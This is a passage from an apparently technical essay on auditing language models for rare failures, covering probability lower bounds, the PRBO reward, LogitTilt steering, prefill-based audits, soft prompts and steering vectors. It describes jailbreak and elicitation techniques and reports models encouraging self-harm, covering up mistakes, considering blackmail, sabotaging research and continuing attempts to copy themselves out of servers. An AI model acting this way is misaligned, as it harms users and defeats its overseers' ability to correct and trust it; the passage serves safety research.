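where the first sum covers every response that shows the behaviour and the second covers those that $q$ can produce. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

$$\log P(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\,[\log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y)].$$

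The right-hand side is minus the divergence used earlier as a defect, and it falls short of $\log P(x)$ by exactly

$$\text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, \text{behaviour})\big),$$

and so equals it when $q$ is the model's own distribution conditioned on the behaviour.

Take a model with just two bad responses, whose probabilities are 0.0008 and 0.0002. The true probability of the behaviour is 0.001. With equal weights, the bound is

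$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{0.0008}{0.5} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{0.0002}{0.5} \approx -7.13,$$

which is the logarithm of 0.0008. Other weights give other bounds:

| Weight on the first response | Weight on the second | Lower bound on the behaviour's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0008 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0008 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0002 |

The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 match the proportions in which the model gives the two responses, so they recover the full 0.001. They also remove the sampling noise, because $p/q$ is 0.001 for both responses. With equal weights, the ratio is 0.0016 for one response and 0.0004 for the other, so a single sample can overstate the true probability, and only the average is a lower bound.

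The rows that put all the weight on one response correspond to ARCA's penalty. For the million wordings, putting all the weight on one response gives a bound of one in a billion, while weighting them all equally gives the true probability of one in 1,000. The average of $\log p$ is −20.7 in both cases. With equal weights, the term $-\log q$ adds 13.8, and the total of −6.9 is the logarithm of 0.001.

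A poor $q$ can make the bound very loose. If there is a third bad response with a probability of $10^{-20}$, and $q$ gives it a tenth of the weight, leaving 0.72 and 0.18 for the two above, the bound drops to about 0.000028, which is 36 times too low. A high bound estimated from enough samples shows that the behaviour is at least that common under the prompt, but a low bound may only mean that $q$ favours responses the model almost never gives.

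### The propensity bound

In 2025, Neil Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce turned this idea into the propensity bound (PRBO), a reward for training investigators when the ordinary score stays flat. As Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, PRBO draws responses from a separate proposal model, $q$, which readily shows the behaviour, instead of from the target. The reward accounts for how likely the target would have been to give the same response.

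Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, write the reward for one response $y$ drawn from $q$ as

$$R(x, y) = \lambda S(x, y) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x),$$

where $S$ is a judge's score. In their version, $S$ runs from −100 for a response that doesn't show the behaviour to 0 for one that meets every criterion.

Suppose the target model refuses under both of two prompts, so an ordinary score can't distinguish them. For each prompt, the proposal model writes a full-scoring response with a log-probability of −40 under $q$. The log-probabilities of these responses under the target model are −65 for the first prompt and −52 for the second. The rewards are the differences, −25 and −12, so the investigator learns to write more prompts like the second. If these rewards were averages over many full-scoring responses, the behaviour's probability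 would be at least one in 72 billion for the first prompt and one in 160,000 for the second.

The graded score extends the bound to behaviours that come in degrees. The same argument as before gives

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[e^{\lambda S(x,y)}\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[R(x, y)].$$

A response that meets every criterion contributes 1 to the average on the left, and weaker responses contribute less. The best $q$ is now proportional to $p(y \mid x)\,e^{\lambda S(x,y)}$, the model's distribution tilted towards high scores. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a training method that samples from a similar tilted distribution to make a model's bad outputs less likely.

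The weight $\lambda$ again sets the trade-off between judge score and probability. At $\lambda = 1.1$, one point of judge score counts as much as a factor of three in probability. If $\lambda$ is too small, the investigator can get more reward from prompts that lead both models to the same harmless answer. At 0.5, a harmless response that is equally likely under both models gets a reward of −50, which is higher than the reward for a full-scoring response that is $e^{60}$ times less likely under the target than under the proposal. If $\lambda$ is too large, small differences in the judge's scores outweigh large differences in probability.

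Once the investigator starts to succeed, the target model's own responses become useful too. A later version of PRBO therefore draws one response $y_q$ from the proposal model and another, $y_p$, from the target, and uses

$$\max\{R(x, y_q),\; \lambda S(x, y_p)\} - \log 2.$$

The target's response needs no correction for improbability, because it comes from $p$ itself. Subtracting $\log 2$ keeps the result a valid bound. Both $e^{R(x, y_q)}$ and $e^{\lambda S(x, y_p)}$ have averages no greater than $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{\lambda S}]$. Half of the larger is at most their mean, so its average is also within that limit. Without subtracting $\log 2$, picking the larger could overstate the expectation by a factor of up to two.

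In a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce reports training investigators with PRBO against Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The investigators found previously unreported behaviours, including models encouraging self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming messages. The training has to reward realism separately from the bound, because asking for the behaviour directly also brings the target model closer to the proposal model. Schwettmann adds that the method finds situations in which a behaviour occurs but doesn't measure how often users get into them.

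When Burzyński and colleagues used the smoother reward, PRBO, to search for jailbreaks, it mostly failed for investigators trained on a single behaviour but had the highest success rates for those trained on several at once. Part of the problem was that the investigator itself often refused to write the prompts, but removing those refusals in one setting fixed only one run in three. Success was also sensitive to the weight $\lambda$. In a sweep on one behaviour, the combined reward led to success in 20% of attempts at $\lambda = 1.1$, but in less than 1% at 0.9 and at 1.3.

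In control terms, PRBO is only half of a collocation method. The investigator adjusts the prompt to reduce the defect, but $q$ stays fixed, so its responses adapt to the target model only through the new prompts it receives.

### Tilting the model's own replies

Skapars and Manino change the responses directly within BLOOM, an auditing tool from Anthropic. Given a short description of a behaviour, BLOOM's auditor model analyses the behaviour, generates scenarios in which it might appear, plays the user in a conversation with the target model, and scores the transcript from 0 to 10. Anthropic used BLOOM to compare 16 frontier models on four behaviours, counting a conversation as a hit if it scored at least 7. BLOOM varies the scenarios but doesn't adapt them to the target model, so it finds rare behaviour only by sampling.

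BLOOM-WILT adds a search to each side of the conversation. On the user's side, it uses G-PAIR, a form of rewriting search. The auditor model receives the last few transcripts for the same scenario, along with the strategy and score of every earlier attempt, and plans a new approach. On the model's side, LogitTilt changes how the target model picks each token of its reply.

LogitTilt runs the target model twice at each step. The first run sees the ordinary conversation $x$. The second also sees a hidden instruction $s$ to show the behaviour and a short opening phrase $\pi$ that discourages refusal. The next token $v$ then has probability proportional to

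$$p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot p(v \mid s, x, \pi, y_{<t})^{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0$, the tilted distribution is the ordinary model's. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the one that leads towards the behaviour has probability 1% in the ordinary run and 90% in the instructed run. Its tilted probability is 21% at $\beta = 1.5$ and 88% at $\beta = 3$. A floor removes any token whose ordinary probability is below $10^{-4}$, however strongly the instructed run favours it. The instruction and the opening phrase never appear in the transcript.

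The rule approximates the ideal $q$ of the lower bound. By Bayes' rule, conditioning the model on a behaviour $B$ would change its token probabilities to

$$p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot \frac{P(B \mid x, y_{<t}, v)}{P(B \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The fraction measures how much choosing $v$ raises the chance that the reply will end in the behaviour. Nobody can compute it directly for a rare behaviour, so LogitTilt uses the instructed model's preference for $v$ instead.

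#### The comparison

Skapars and Manino tested four models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters on eight behaviours. Seven were harmful, such as political bias and dangerous medical advice. The eighth, a harmless control, was mentioning goblins in an unrelated conversation. Every method used the same 100 scenarios per behaviour, generated with BLOOM, and each conversation had three exchanges. The judge gave lower scores when the user had simply told the model to misbehave. The results below report the judge's score as a percentage, called behaviour presence.

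Every method except the one that holds a single conversation had about as much time as BLOOM needs to hold eight conversations per scenario. If a method produced several conversations for a scenario, Skapars and Manino kept one. They chose the highest-scoring conversations they could while keeping the replies, on average, at least as probable under the unmodified model as those from best-of-N (ordinary BLOOM with eight tries).

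The main comparison was on Qwen3.5-4B, with encouragement of self-harm as the behaviour to elicit. The last two columns give the average probability of the reply tokens under the unmodified model, first as an ordinary mean and then as a geometric mean, which gives more weight to improbable tokens.

| Method | What it searches or changes | Behaviour presence | Mean token probability | Geometric mean |
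|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, one conversation | Nothing | 23.5% | 50.4% | 26.8% |
| Best-of-N | Nothing, but keeps the best of several conversations | 51.0% | 51.1% | 27.5% |
| BEAST-in | Adds tokens to the user's message | 31.7% | 51.5% | 28.0% |
| FLRT | Adds, deletes and swaps tokens in the user's message | 33.5% | 49.6% | 25.8% |
| G-PAIR | Rewrites the user's messages in light of earlier scores | 66.2% | 51.4% | 27.6% |
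| BEAST-out | Builds the reply in chunks, keeping the best | 51.3% | 47.1% | 21.6% |
| TokenBias | Favours a fixed set of related words in the reply | 64.7% | 50.4% | 24.8% |
| LogitTilt | Tilts the reply as described above | 99.5% | 54.4% | 37.1% |
| WILT | Combines G-PAIR and LogitTilt | 100.0% | 56.0% | 40.0% |

Moving the BEAST search from the message to the reply raised its score by 19.6 points. The two versions use different scores to guide the search, so the move may not explain the whole gain. The low results for BEAST-in and FLRT are also partly due to the small budget. Running eight conversations for each of 100 scenarios takes about 50 minutes on a workstation with two GPUs, or 30 seconds per scenario, while Thompson and colleagues' token search took about 200 seconds on a single prompt. FLRT also ran without the gradients it can normally use.

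The judge helped choose the transcripts it scored, which could have inflated the results. As a check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescored the same transcripts. LogitTilt got 96.0% and WILT 94.1%, against 55.4% for G-PAIR and 44.3% for best-of-N. TokenBias fell from 64.7% to 44.9%, so its apparent gain over best-of-N depended on the judge.

WILT scored higher than best-of-N in 30 of the 32 combinations of four models and eight behaviours. The two exceptions were encouraging self-harm and strategic deception, both on Gemma-4-E4B. Several of WILT's leads on that model were two points or less, too small to mean much. The instructed run sometimes refused to encourage self-harm despite its instructions, and tilting towards a refusal can't produce the behaviour.

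On the other models, the gains were often large enough to change an audit's conclusion. Best-of-N made Qwen look more than 30 points safer than Llama-3.2-3B on reinforcing delusions, encouraging self-harm and giving dangerous medical advice. Under WILT, both models scored nearly 100% on delusions and self-harm, while Qwen scored 92.6% and Llama 81.5% on medical advice.

### What average token probability measures

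It is easy to get a high behaviour presence score from an altered model. When Skapars and Manino sampled replies from the instructed run alone, with no tilting and no floor, behaviour presence was already 99.0%, but the geometric mean of the token probabilities was only 13.4%, compared with 37.1% for LogitTilt. The argument for LogitTilt therefore depends on the unmodified model being one that might have given the same replies. As evidence, the table shows that the tokens in LogitTilt's replies are, on average, more probable than those in ordinary replies.

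A reply can have a high average token probability even if its most important token is very unlikely. Suppose a reply has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.6. If the token where the model turns from refusing to complying had a probability of 0.0001 instead, the whole reply would be 6,000 times less likely. Its mean token probability would fall only from 0.600 to 0.594, and its geometric mean from 0.60 to 0.55. LogitTilt's floor applies to each token separately, so it would allow this token and many more like it in the same reply.

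Even an accurate probability for a whole reply would not show how often the model gives replies of that kind. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a run of 100 heads is 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But 100 tosses are far more likely to produce a mix of heads and tails, because there are so many more mixed sequences. Similarly, the geometric means in the table imply that a 200-token LogitTilt reply is about $10^{26}$ times as probable as an ordinary best-of-N reply of the same length, but that doesn't mean the model encourages self-harm more often than it does anything else.

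The tilt also raises the averages for a reason unrelated to the behaviour. Where the two runs agree, multiplying their probabilities sharpens the preference they share. If both give one token 70% and another 30%, the first rises to 89% at $\beta = 1.5$. Skapars and Manino tested this effect by sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the probabilities again. The geometric mean fell from 37.1% to 31.7%, compared with 27.8% for ordinary replies in that test, and the arithmetic mean returned almost to its usual level. So more than half of the apparent gain in plausibility came from the sharpening. Behaviour presence stayed at 97.6%, so the sharpening doesn't explain why the elicitation succeeds.

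The goblin results show that mean token probability can be a misleading measure of naturalness. With eight tries per scenario, Qwen scored 11.9% for mentioning goblins, close to the judge's minimum of about 10%. LogitTilt raised the score to 98.3%, and mean token probability rose from 58.3% to 62.5%. By that measure, Qwen's talk of goblins is more natural than its ordinary conversation, although it almost never mentions them without steering.

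The lower bound is a better test, and LogitTilt already computes everything it requires. For each tilted reply that shows the behaviour, the auditor can add up $\log p - \log q$ over the tokens, where $q$ is the tilted distribution after the floor. For a given message, the average of these sums plus the logarithm of the fraction of tilted replies that show the behaviour is a lower bound on the log-probability that the unmodified model shows it. Each token that the tilt made more likely lowers the sum by the full increase in its log-probability, even if it is a single unlikely turn towards compliance. Averaging $p/q$ instead of its logarithm estimates the failure rate itself, a technique called importance sampling.

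Skapars and Manino also checked directly whether the unmodified model shows the behaviours. They gave it the same opening messages and counted how many ordinary replies it took for the best one to score as high as a single tilted reply, on average over 100 scenarios. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, the number ranged from 11 to 898 (for encouraging self-harm on Qwen), with a median of 48.5. These models do show the behaviours without any tilt, and this check is much stronger evidence of that than the token averages. However, ordinary sampling found different replies from the tilted ones, so the check supports the claim that the model can misbehave after those messages but doesn't confirm any particular transcript. The check also covers only behaviours that appear within hundreds of tries, so a one-in-a-million failure would have been too rare for it to find. The six combinations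 did not include goblins.

The check used a single reply, while the main results come from conversations with three, where the second and third replies follow ones that LogitTilt has already altered. After a hopeless reply to a distressed user, the model may be likely to continue in the same way, so later tokens can be probable even in a conversation that would hardly ever occur without LogitTilt. WILT's changes to the user's messages don't correct for this, because G-PAIR revises them to raise the judge's score of the tilted conversation. The improbability of the replies affects only the tuning of $\beta$ and the choice of which transcripts to keep.

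## Starting the search in the middle of a conversation

Some failures appear only late in a conversation. A coding agent can't cover up a mistake until it has made one, so an auditor who starts every test from an empty chat may run thousands of conversations without reaching a point where a cover-up is possible. It is more efficient to write or copy the earlier turns, present them to the target model as its own history, and run the model from there. Text that someone else has placed on the model's side of a conversation is called a prefill.

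Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one conversation in 10,000 and then covers it up half of the time. An auditor who starts from the beginning needs about 20,000 conversations to see one cover-up. An auditor who starts from a transcript that already contains the mistake needs about two. If $h$ is the partial transcript,

$$P(\text{failure by way of } h) = P(\text{reaching } h) \times P(\text{failure} \mid h),$$

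and the shortened test measures only the second factor.

The partial transcripts correspond to the guessed starting states in multiple shooting. The auditors described below don't make this comparison, and most of them don't try to connect the segments.

### The procedure for a transcript

Carried over to conversations, multiple shooting would have four steps:

1. Choose partial transcripts that seem close to the failure.
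2. Run the target model from each one, searching over the user's later messages.
3. Measure how improbable the model's earlier replies are, given what comes before them.
4. Rewrite the improbable replies, or the messages that lead to them, until the model might plausibly have produced the whole transcript.

Choosing a starting point requires some idea of which unfinished conversations are promising. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) argues more generally that rare-event methods need a score that is informative on partial trajectories to guide a search towards an event nobody has seen yet.

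For the third step, the total improbability of the earlier replies needs a baseline, because it grows with length, and entropy can provide one. The surprise of a token is $S_t = -\log p$, and the entropy $H_t$ is the average surprise the model's own distribution would give at that position. As G. and Lindsey (2026) note in *From Simulation to Enaction*, the two are equal on average when the model samples the text itself. The excess

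$$\sum_t (S_t - H_t)$$

therefore averages zero over genuine replies. If the surprise of a single token typically varies by 1.5 around its expected value, the excess of a 200-token reply varies by about 21, so an excess of 60 would be suspicious. The auditor should still check individual tokens, since one with a probability of 0.0001 adds only about 9.

*Thought Branches* offers a way to do the fourth step, although it deals with a model's written reasoning rather than conversations. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern while a model was considering blackmail. They wrote or borrowed some of these sentences, and got others by sampling many continuations from the model at that point and keeping those with the right meaning. The written and borrowed sentences barely changed how often the model went on to blackmail. The sampled ones had much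 larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The model often ignored or quickly overrode text that didn't fit its reasoning, so inserting poorly fitting text can hide an effect that better-fitting text would reveal.

Resampling also gives an estimate of how likely the join is. If one in 200 sampled replies has the required meaning, the model gives a reply with that meaning, in any wording, about 0.5% of the time.

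### Where audits get their starting points

Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, an auditor model plays the user and can return the conversation to an earlier checkpoint to try a different message. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains that the auditor remembers the abandoned branch but the target model doesn't. The target wrote every reply before the checkpoint, so the earlier conversation needs no repair before a new branch continues from it, but the auditor can start only from points that a conversation has already reached. The auditor can also prefill the target's replies, but Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* says this option is off by default because many frontier models no longer allow it.

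In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations that users had held with one model and had its successor write the next reply. To measure the effect of using another model's history, they had GPT-5.4 continue both GPT-5.2's conversations and its own. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, they estimate that the difference in history alone would have put the predicted rate off by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Differences between the simulated and real environments caused larger errors. The estimate is reassuring about copied transcripts, but the two models are closely related, and a transcript from an unrelated model might fit less well.

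Two other studies start from less natural material. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) copies opening turns from benchmarks. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic transcripts of an AI agent misbehaving.

| Audit | Starting point | Check on the join | Revision of the earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
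| Petri, with default settings | A checkpoint in the target's own conversation | None needed | Returns to a checkpoint and changes the user's message |
| Williams and colleagues | Real conversations with an earlier model | Compares failure rates after borrowed and own histories | None |
| Huang and colleagues | Benchmark turns, in two of three tasks | None | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Synthetic misconduct | Another model judges realism; the target says whether it wrote the turns | Rewriting for realism before the target sees the transcript |

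None of these audits measures how probable the earlier replies are under the target model, although anyone with access to the model's output probabilities could.

### Searching over the later turns

Huang and colleagues sort elicitation methods by how they use the target model. Some rely only on prior knowledge, such as a fixed set of test questions. Offline methods learn from past exchanges with the target. Online methods send the target new messages and improve based on its responses.

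The paper's own online method, EMBER, trains a small model, Qwen3-4B, to play the user. For each partial conversation, it samples 32 messages, runs the target on each, and reinforces the messages that score above average. In the two-message version, each of the 32 branches continues with one reply and one further message. The user model writes a short strategy before each message. On one target, this raised the success rate from about 40% to almost 80%.

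They used three tasks:

- **Self-affirmation:** the user disputes a correct answer, and the target fails if it says that it made a mistake. There were 73 cases.
- **Inference memory:** the target fails if it forgets something the user said earlier, such as a shellfish allergy. There were 20 cases.
- **Jailbreaking:** the target has to produce one of 574 harmful strings, with no earlier conversation.

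The table shows their success rates averaged over five target models: Mistral 0.3-7B, Llama 3.1-8B, and Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

| Method | Self-affirmation | Inference memory | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark questions | 4% | 25% | – |
| Untrained user model | 2% | 8% | 4% |
| Offline training | 10% | 0% | 14% |
| EMBER, one message | 42% | 15% | 77% |
| EMBER, two messages | 39% | 19% | 35% |

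The paper's headline averages of 45%, 19% and 77% come from the better version of EMBER for each target. Reaching such rates took a few thousand queries to the target per task. The offline method trained on 140,000 conversations, though an auditor can reuse that training for any number of behaviours.

The benchmark questions for self-affirmation produced no failures in Llama 3.1 or the two smaller Qwen models. Most of those questions challenge the answer politely, such as "Are you sure?", but Llama gave in to a blunt demand to acknowledge its mistake. A fixed script also can't respond to the target's replies. In one conversation, Qwen3-8B correctly stood by Novak Djokovic as the winner of the 2021 Australian Open after one challenge. The user model then accused Qwen of having admitted an error, and Qwen apologized and named Alexander Zverev.

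The benchmark found more inference memory failures than EMBER in three of the five targets. It has only 20 cases, so its best score of 40% is eight failures. Even so, the evidence that fixed tests go out of date is much clearer for self-affirmation than for memory.

Adding messages didn't reliably help. In a test on Mistral, both the success rate and the efficiency fell as the number of messages rose from one to three. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it becomes harder to tell which message led to the reward, and because the user model starts with a bias towards direct approaches. Splitting the conversation into segments, each with its own intermediate target, might ease the first problem, but EMBER, like single shooting, runs each conversation to the end before scoring it.

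The copied turns probably do little harm in the self-affirmation task. Many of them are short, correct answers, for example that Russia is the largest country by area, and most models would say something similar. A transcript in which the model has been stealing data is much further from what most models would do.

### Continuing a transcript of misconduct

Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 500 such transcripts, in which agents sabotaged research, accessed data without permission or copied model weights out of a company. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each transcript looked realistic, and the program revised it until it passed. The experimenters then cut each transcript just before a late message that contained misconduct and had the target model continue it.

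Recent models usually declined to continue the misconduct. About 94% of GPT-5.2's continuations were free of misconduct, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Far fewer continuations acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 did so most often, at about 48%, while most models were below 10%.

The experimenters then asked the model whether it had written the earlier messages or someone had inserted them. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts. But the experimenters had no genuine transcripts of the model behaving this badly, so they couldn't measure how often it would disown its own misconduct. That rate may be high, since Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work, as well as most of other models', when shown coding transcripts. The question also mentioned the possibility of a prefill attack. In a separate test,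 models that were only asked to continue an altered conversation almost never mentioned the alteration.

A milder experiment had proper controls. It used everyday choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters, where a model gave the same answer to seven versions of the question. The experimenters inserted text arguing for the option the model hadn't chosen, either in its reasoning, at the start of its answer or in an earlier turn. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were placed, and never flagged an unaltered conversation.

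#### Noticing and changing course

If a model behaves well because it recognizes a prefill, the test makes it look safer than it is. But the preference experiments suggest that recognizing a prefill and departing from it are largely separate, with a correlation of only 0.08 across all models and conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes flagged the inserted text but followed it, and sometimes returned to its usual choice while claiming the inserted text as its own.

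A mismatch in style mainly affects whether a model flags the inserted text, while a mismatch with its preferences mainly affects whether it changes course. When the inserted reasoning was about ethics and AI alignment, Claude Opus 4.5 departed from the prefill 87% of the time, up from 49% on the everyday choices, but its detection accuracy fell from 67% to 53%, close to chance. It often treated the inserted text as its own mistake. The low rate of continued misconduct in the 500 transcripts could therefore come mostly from safety training. Warning a model in advance about possible prefills made it flag and resist them more often, but also caused more false alarms.

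### Why the model can detect the defect

A pendulum released from a given angle and speed swings the same way however it got there. In a strict sense this is also true of a language model, because identical text produces identical hidden states no matter who wrote it. But a model can detect text that it would have been unlikely to write, and the defect measures how unlikely that text is.

G. and Lindsey found such a signal inside Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model's hidden states represent how surprising the latest token was, and pushing them towards higher surprise made the model less certain about the next token. In a comparison of five large chat models, each was more certain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's answers to the same questions. This difference was close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and grew with model size.

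This surprise signal can change a model's behaviour without leading it to report a prefill. When asked whether the start of its answer had been inserted, the model compared the answer's topic with the topic it had settled on while reading the question, and the surprise signal played no part. Replacing its stored record of the question with one that matched the inserted topic mostly stopped it from detecting the insertion.

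Better joins should therefore be harder to detect, and some evidence suggests they are. When Wang and colleagues gave the writer of the prefills five examples of Claude Opus 4.5's ordinary answers to imitate, Claude's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for inserted reasoning and from 35% to zero for inserted openings. Software artifacts can also reveal a prefill. In some of their transcripts, the testing software had added tags that its transcript viewer didn't show, and Claude cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the messages.

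### The cost of not knowing how the model got there

Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that when a scenario led the model to believe it had already begun copying itself out of the company's servers, it generally continued the attempt. Starting such an attempt was much rarer and harder to elicit. Testing only from the beginning of a conversation might therefore have missed a weakness that ordinary training had done little to correct, though an auditor who reported only the continuations would have greatly overstated the risk.

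Whether an invented history is a relaxation depends on the service. If users can write the model's earlier turns, an attacker can send the exact transcript the auditor used, so the failure is real for that service. If they can't, the auditor still needs to find a way to reach the starting point through a real conversation.

Sampling in stages could supply one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. At each stage, it discards the samples furthest from the event and continues from copies of the rest. The paper doesn't apply this to conversation turns, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a transcript needs three unusual replies, each occurring one time in 100 after the previous one. Ordinary sampling would need about a million conversations to produce all three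 once. An auditor who draws 1,000 replies at each stage and continues from the ten or so that qualify can produce all three with 3,000 replies.

The model produced the surviving conversations itself, so the joins between their stages don't need fixing. If none of the 1,000 replies at some stage qualifies, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the model gives a qualifying reply there less than about 0.3% of the time, and must look for a different message to send before it.

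## Letting hidden states, embeddings or weights depart from the real model

An auditor who writes the earlier turns of a conversation changes the model's input, but the model still processes it as usual. An auditor with white-box access can also change the processing by setting hidden states directly, feeding in vectors that match no token, or altering the weights. Hidden states, input vectors and weights are all lists of numbers that can change by tiny amounts, so a search can follow gradients instead of swapping tokens. But the search may create the behaviour rather than find it in the model.

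### A penalty at every layer

In the layer-by-layer version of collocation, the search varies the text and all the hidden states together. If $E(x)$ is the list of embeddings for the text $x$, $z_k$ is the set of hidden states after layer $k$, and $\phi_k$ is the next layer, the search solves

$$\max_{x,\,z_1,\dots,z_L} \; U(z_L) - \frac{\eta}{2} \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} \|z_{k+1} - \phi_k(z_k)\|^2, \qquad z_0 = E(x).$$

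If the auditor wants a specific response, the program appends it to the prompt, and $U$ is the response's log-probability, which depends only on the final hidden states. The search can start with hidden states that score well and a prompt that doesn't produce them. Gradient steps adjust the hidden states in all layers at once, token swaps adjust the prompt, and the weight $\eta$ gradually rises. If every defect reaches zero, the prompt produces those states.

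The penalty favours small early defects that later layers amplify. Suppose each of three layers doubles a number, the search must raise the final output by 1, and the penalty is the sum of the squared defects. A single defect after the last layer would have to be 1, and the penalty would be 1. A single defect after the first layer would only have to be ¼, because the next two layers multiply it by four, and the penalty would be 1/16. The penalty is smallest, at 1/21, when the defects after the first, second and third layers are 4/21, 2/21 and 1/21.

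Lifted neural networks use the same device in training. As Zach (2025) explains in *Strengthening the Internal Adversarial Robustness in Lifted Neural Networks*, these networks treat their internal activations as variables to optimize, instead of computing them in a forward pass. With weights $W$, prediction error $\ell$ and activation functions $f_k$, training solves

$$\min_{W} \min_{z} \; \ell(z) + \frac{1}{2\beta} \sum_k \|z_k - f_k(W_{k-1} z_{k-1})\|^2.$$

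An adversarial version searches for activations that maximize the error minus the same penalty, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error at those activations. If a behaviour score replaces the error, the search for activations maximizes the auditor's objective.

Zach also derives a lower limit on the penalty weight $1/\beta$. Below it, the search may be able to increase a squared error forever by pushing the activations further and further. The weight must be more than 21 in the three-layer example and more than 349,525 with ten doubling layers. A log-probability can't rise above zero, so using one as the score prevents endless growth, but a weak penalty could still let the hidden states move far from any that text produces.

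Zach's experiments used small image classifiers, including one with two hidden layers that was trained on 5,000 pictures of clothing. None of the language-model methods below solves the full layer-wise problem, which requires finishing with every defect at zero and a prompt made of real tokens.

### Soft prompts

A soft prompt leaves the layers alone and relaxes only the input. With the weights fixed, gradient ascent looks for the $n$ input vectors that make a chosen response $y$ most likely:

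$$\max_{e_1,\dots,e_n \in \mathbb{R}^d} \; \log p(y \mid e_1, \dots, e_n).$$

The vectors don't have to be token embeddings. Every layer works normally, so all the layer defects are zero, and the only missing constraint is the one on the controls.

A free vector can hold far more than a token. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) reports that Llama-3.2-1B could reproduce 7,168 tokens of text from 16 input vectors trained to store it, or 448 tokens per vector. A soft prompt can therefore contain the entire response the auditor hopes to elicit.

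Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much of a model's output such vectors can dictate. The attack altered the vectors of the first few tokens, just after the embedding layer, to make greedy decoding reproduce a chosen continuation exactly. In models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the longest continuation that the attack could force was about

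$$t_{\max} = \kappa f \frac{a}{n},$$

where $a$ is the number of tokens whose vectors the attack could alter and $f$ is the fraction of the numbers in each vector that it could change. The same alteration had to work on $n$ different texts, each with its own target continuation. The constant $\kappa$ depends on the model, and reached about 100 output tokens per altered vector.

Replacing tokens gave much less control than altering their vectors. In a model with 70 million parameters, dictating one output token took about eight replaced tokens, but only about 1/24 of one vector. Most of the difference comes from how much information each input can hold. A vector of 512 numbers with 16 bits each holds 8,192 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 holds about 16. Fort found that the two attacks' strengths per bit of input were within a factor of two of each other. Distance didn't offer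 much protection either, since altering the first token's vector could still dictate about eight tokens at the end, with about 1,000 tokens of text in between.

These results support a serious objection to relaxed searches. If one free vector can make a model output 100 chosen tokens, an auditor who elicits a 100-token harmful response with a soft prompt has learned almost nothing about the model.

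The same problem affects tests of what models know. Researchers search for prompts that get a model to complete sentences with the right facts, but the optimized prompts can supply answers the model doesn't know. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, developed a search over continuous vectors that correctly predicted an additional 6.4% of the facts in a standard benchmark. They then found that such prompts could exploit regularities in their training data. For example, if most of the people in the training data spoke French, a prompt could learn to favour "French" whatever the model knew about a particular person. According to the survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), optimized prompts can even retrieve facts from randomly initialized models, which have learned nothing.

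#### Small budgets and controls

One way to answer the objection is to limit the search so much that it can't write the response itself. Under Fort's formula, if one vector can dictate 100 tokens, a search that may change only 1% of the vector can dictate about one. If that search still gets a coherent harmful answer of 100 tokens, the model must have supplied most of it. Requiring one whole vector to work on 200 prompts has a similar effect, because it can dictate only half a token of each response. However, a single token can be enough to turn a refusal into compliance. A search this limited can therefore show that the model is able to produce a harmful answer, but not that it would start giving one without the intervention.

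The auditor can also run the same search on a control, such as a random network or a similar model without the behaviour. If the search succeeds equally often on the control, its success on the target isn't evidence that the target has the behaviour. It is hard to find a control that differs from the target only in the behaviour.

A third option is to use an objective that doesn't mention the behaviour, so that the search has no reason to create it.

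### Steering without a target

Auditors usually build a steering vector by running the model on two sets of text, such as honest and dishonest answers, and taking the difference between the average hidden states at one layer. Adding this vector during later runs leaves a permanent defect at that layer.

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced a way to find steering vectors without any examples of the behaviour. The search adds a vector $\theta$ of fixed length $R$ at an early layer and chooses its direction to change a later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form, for one prompt, the objective is

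$$\max_{\|\theta\| = R} \; \sum_t \|z_t(\theta) - z_t(0)\|^2,$$

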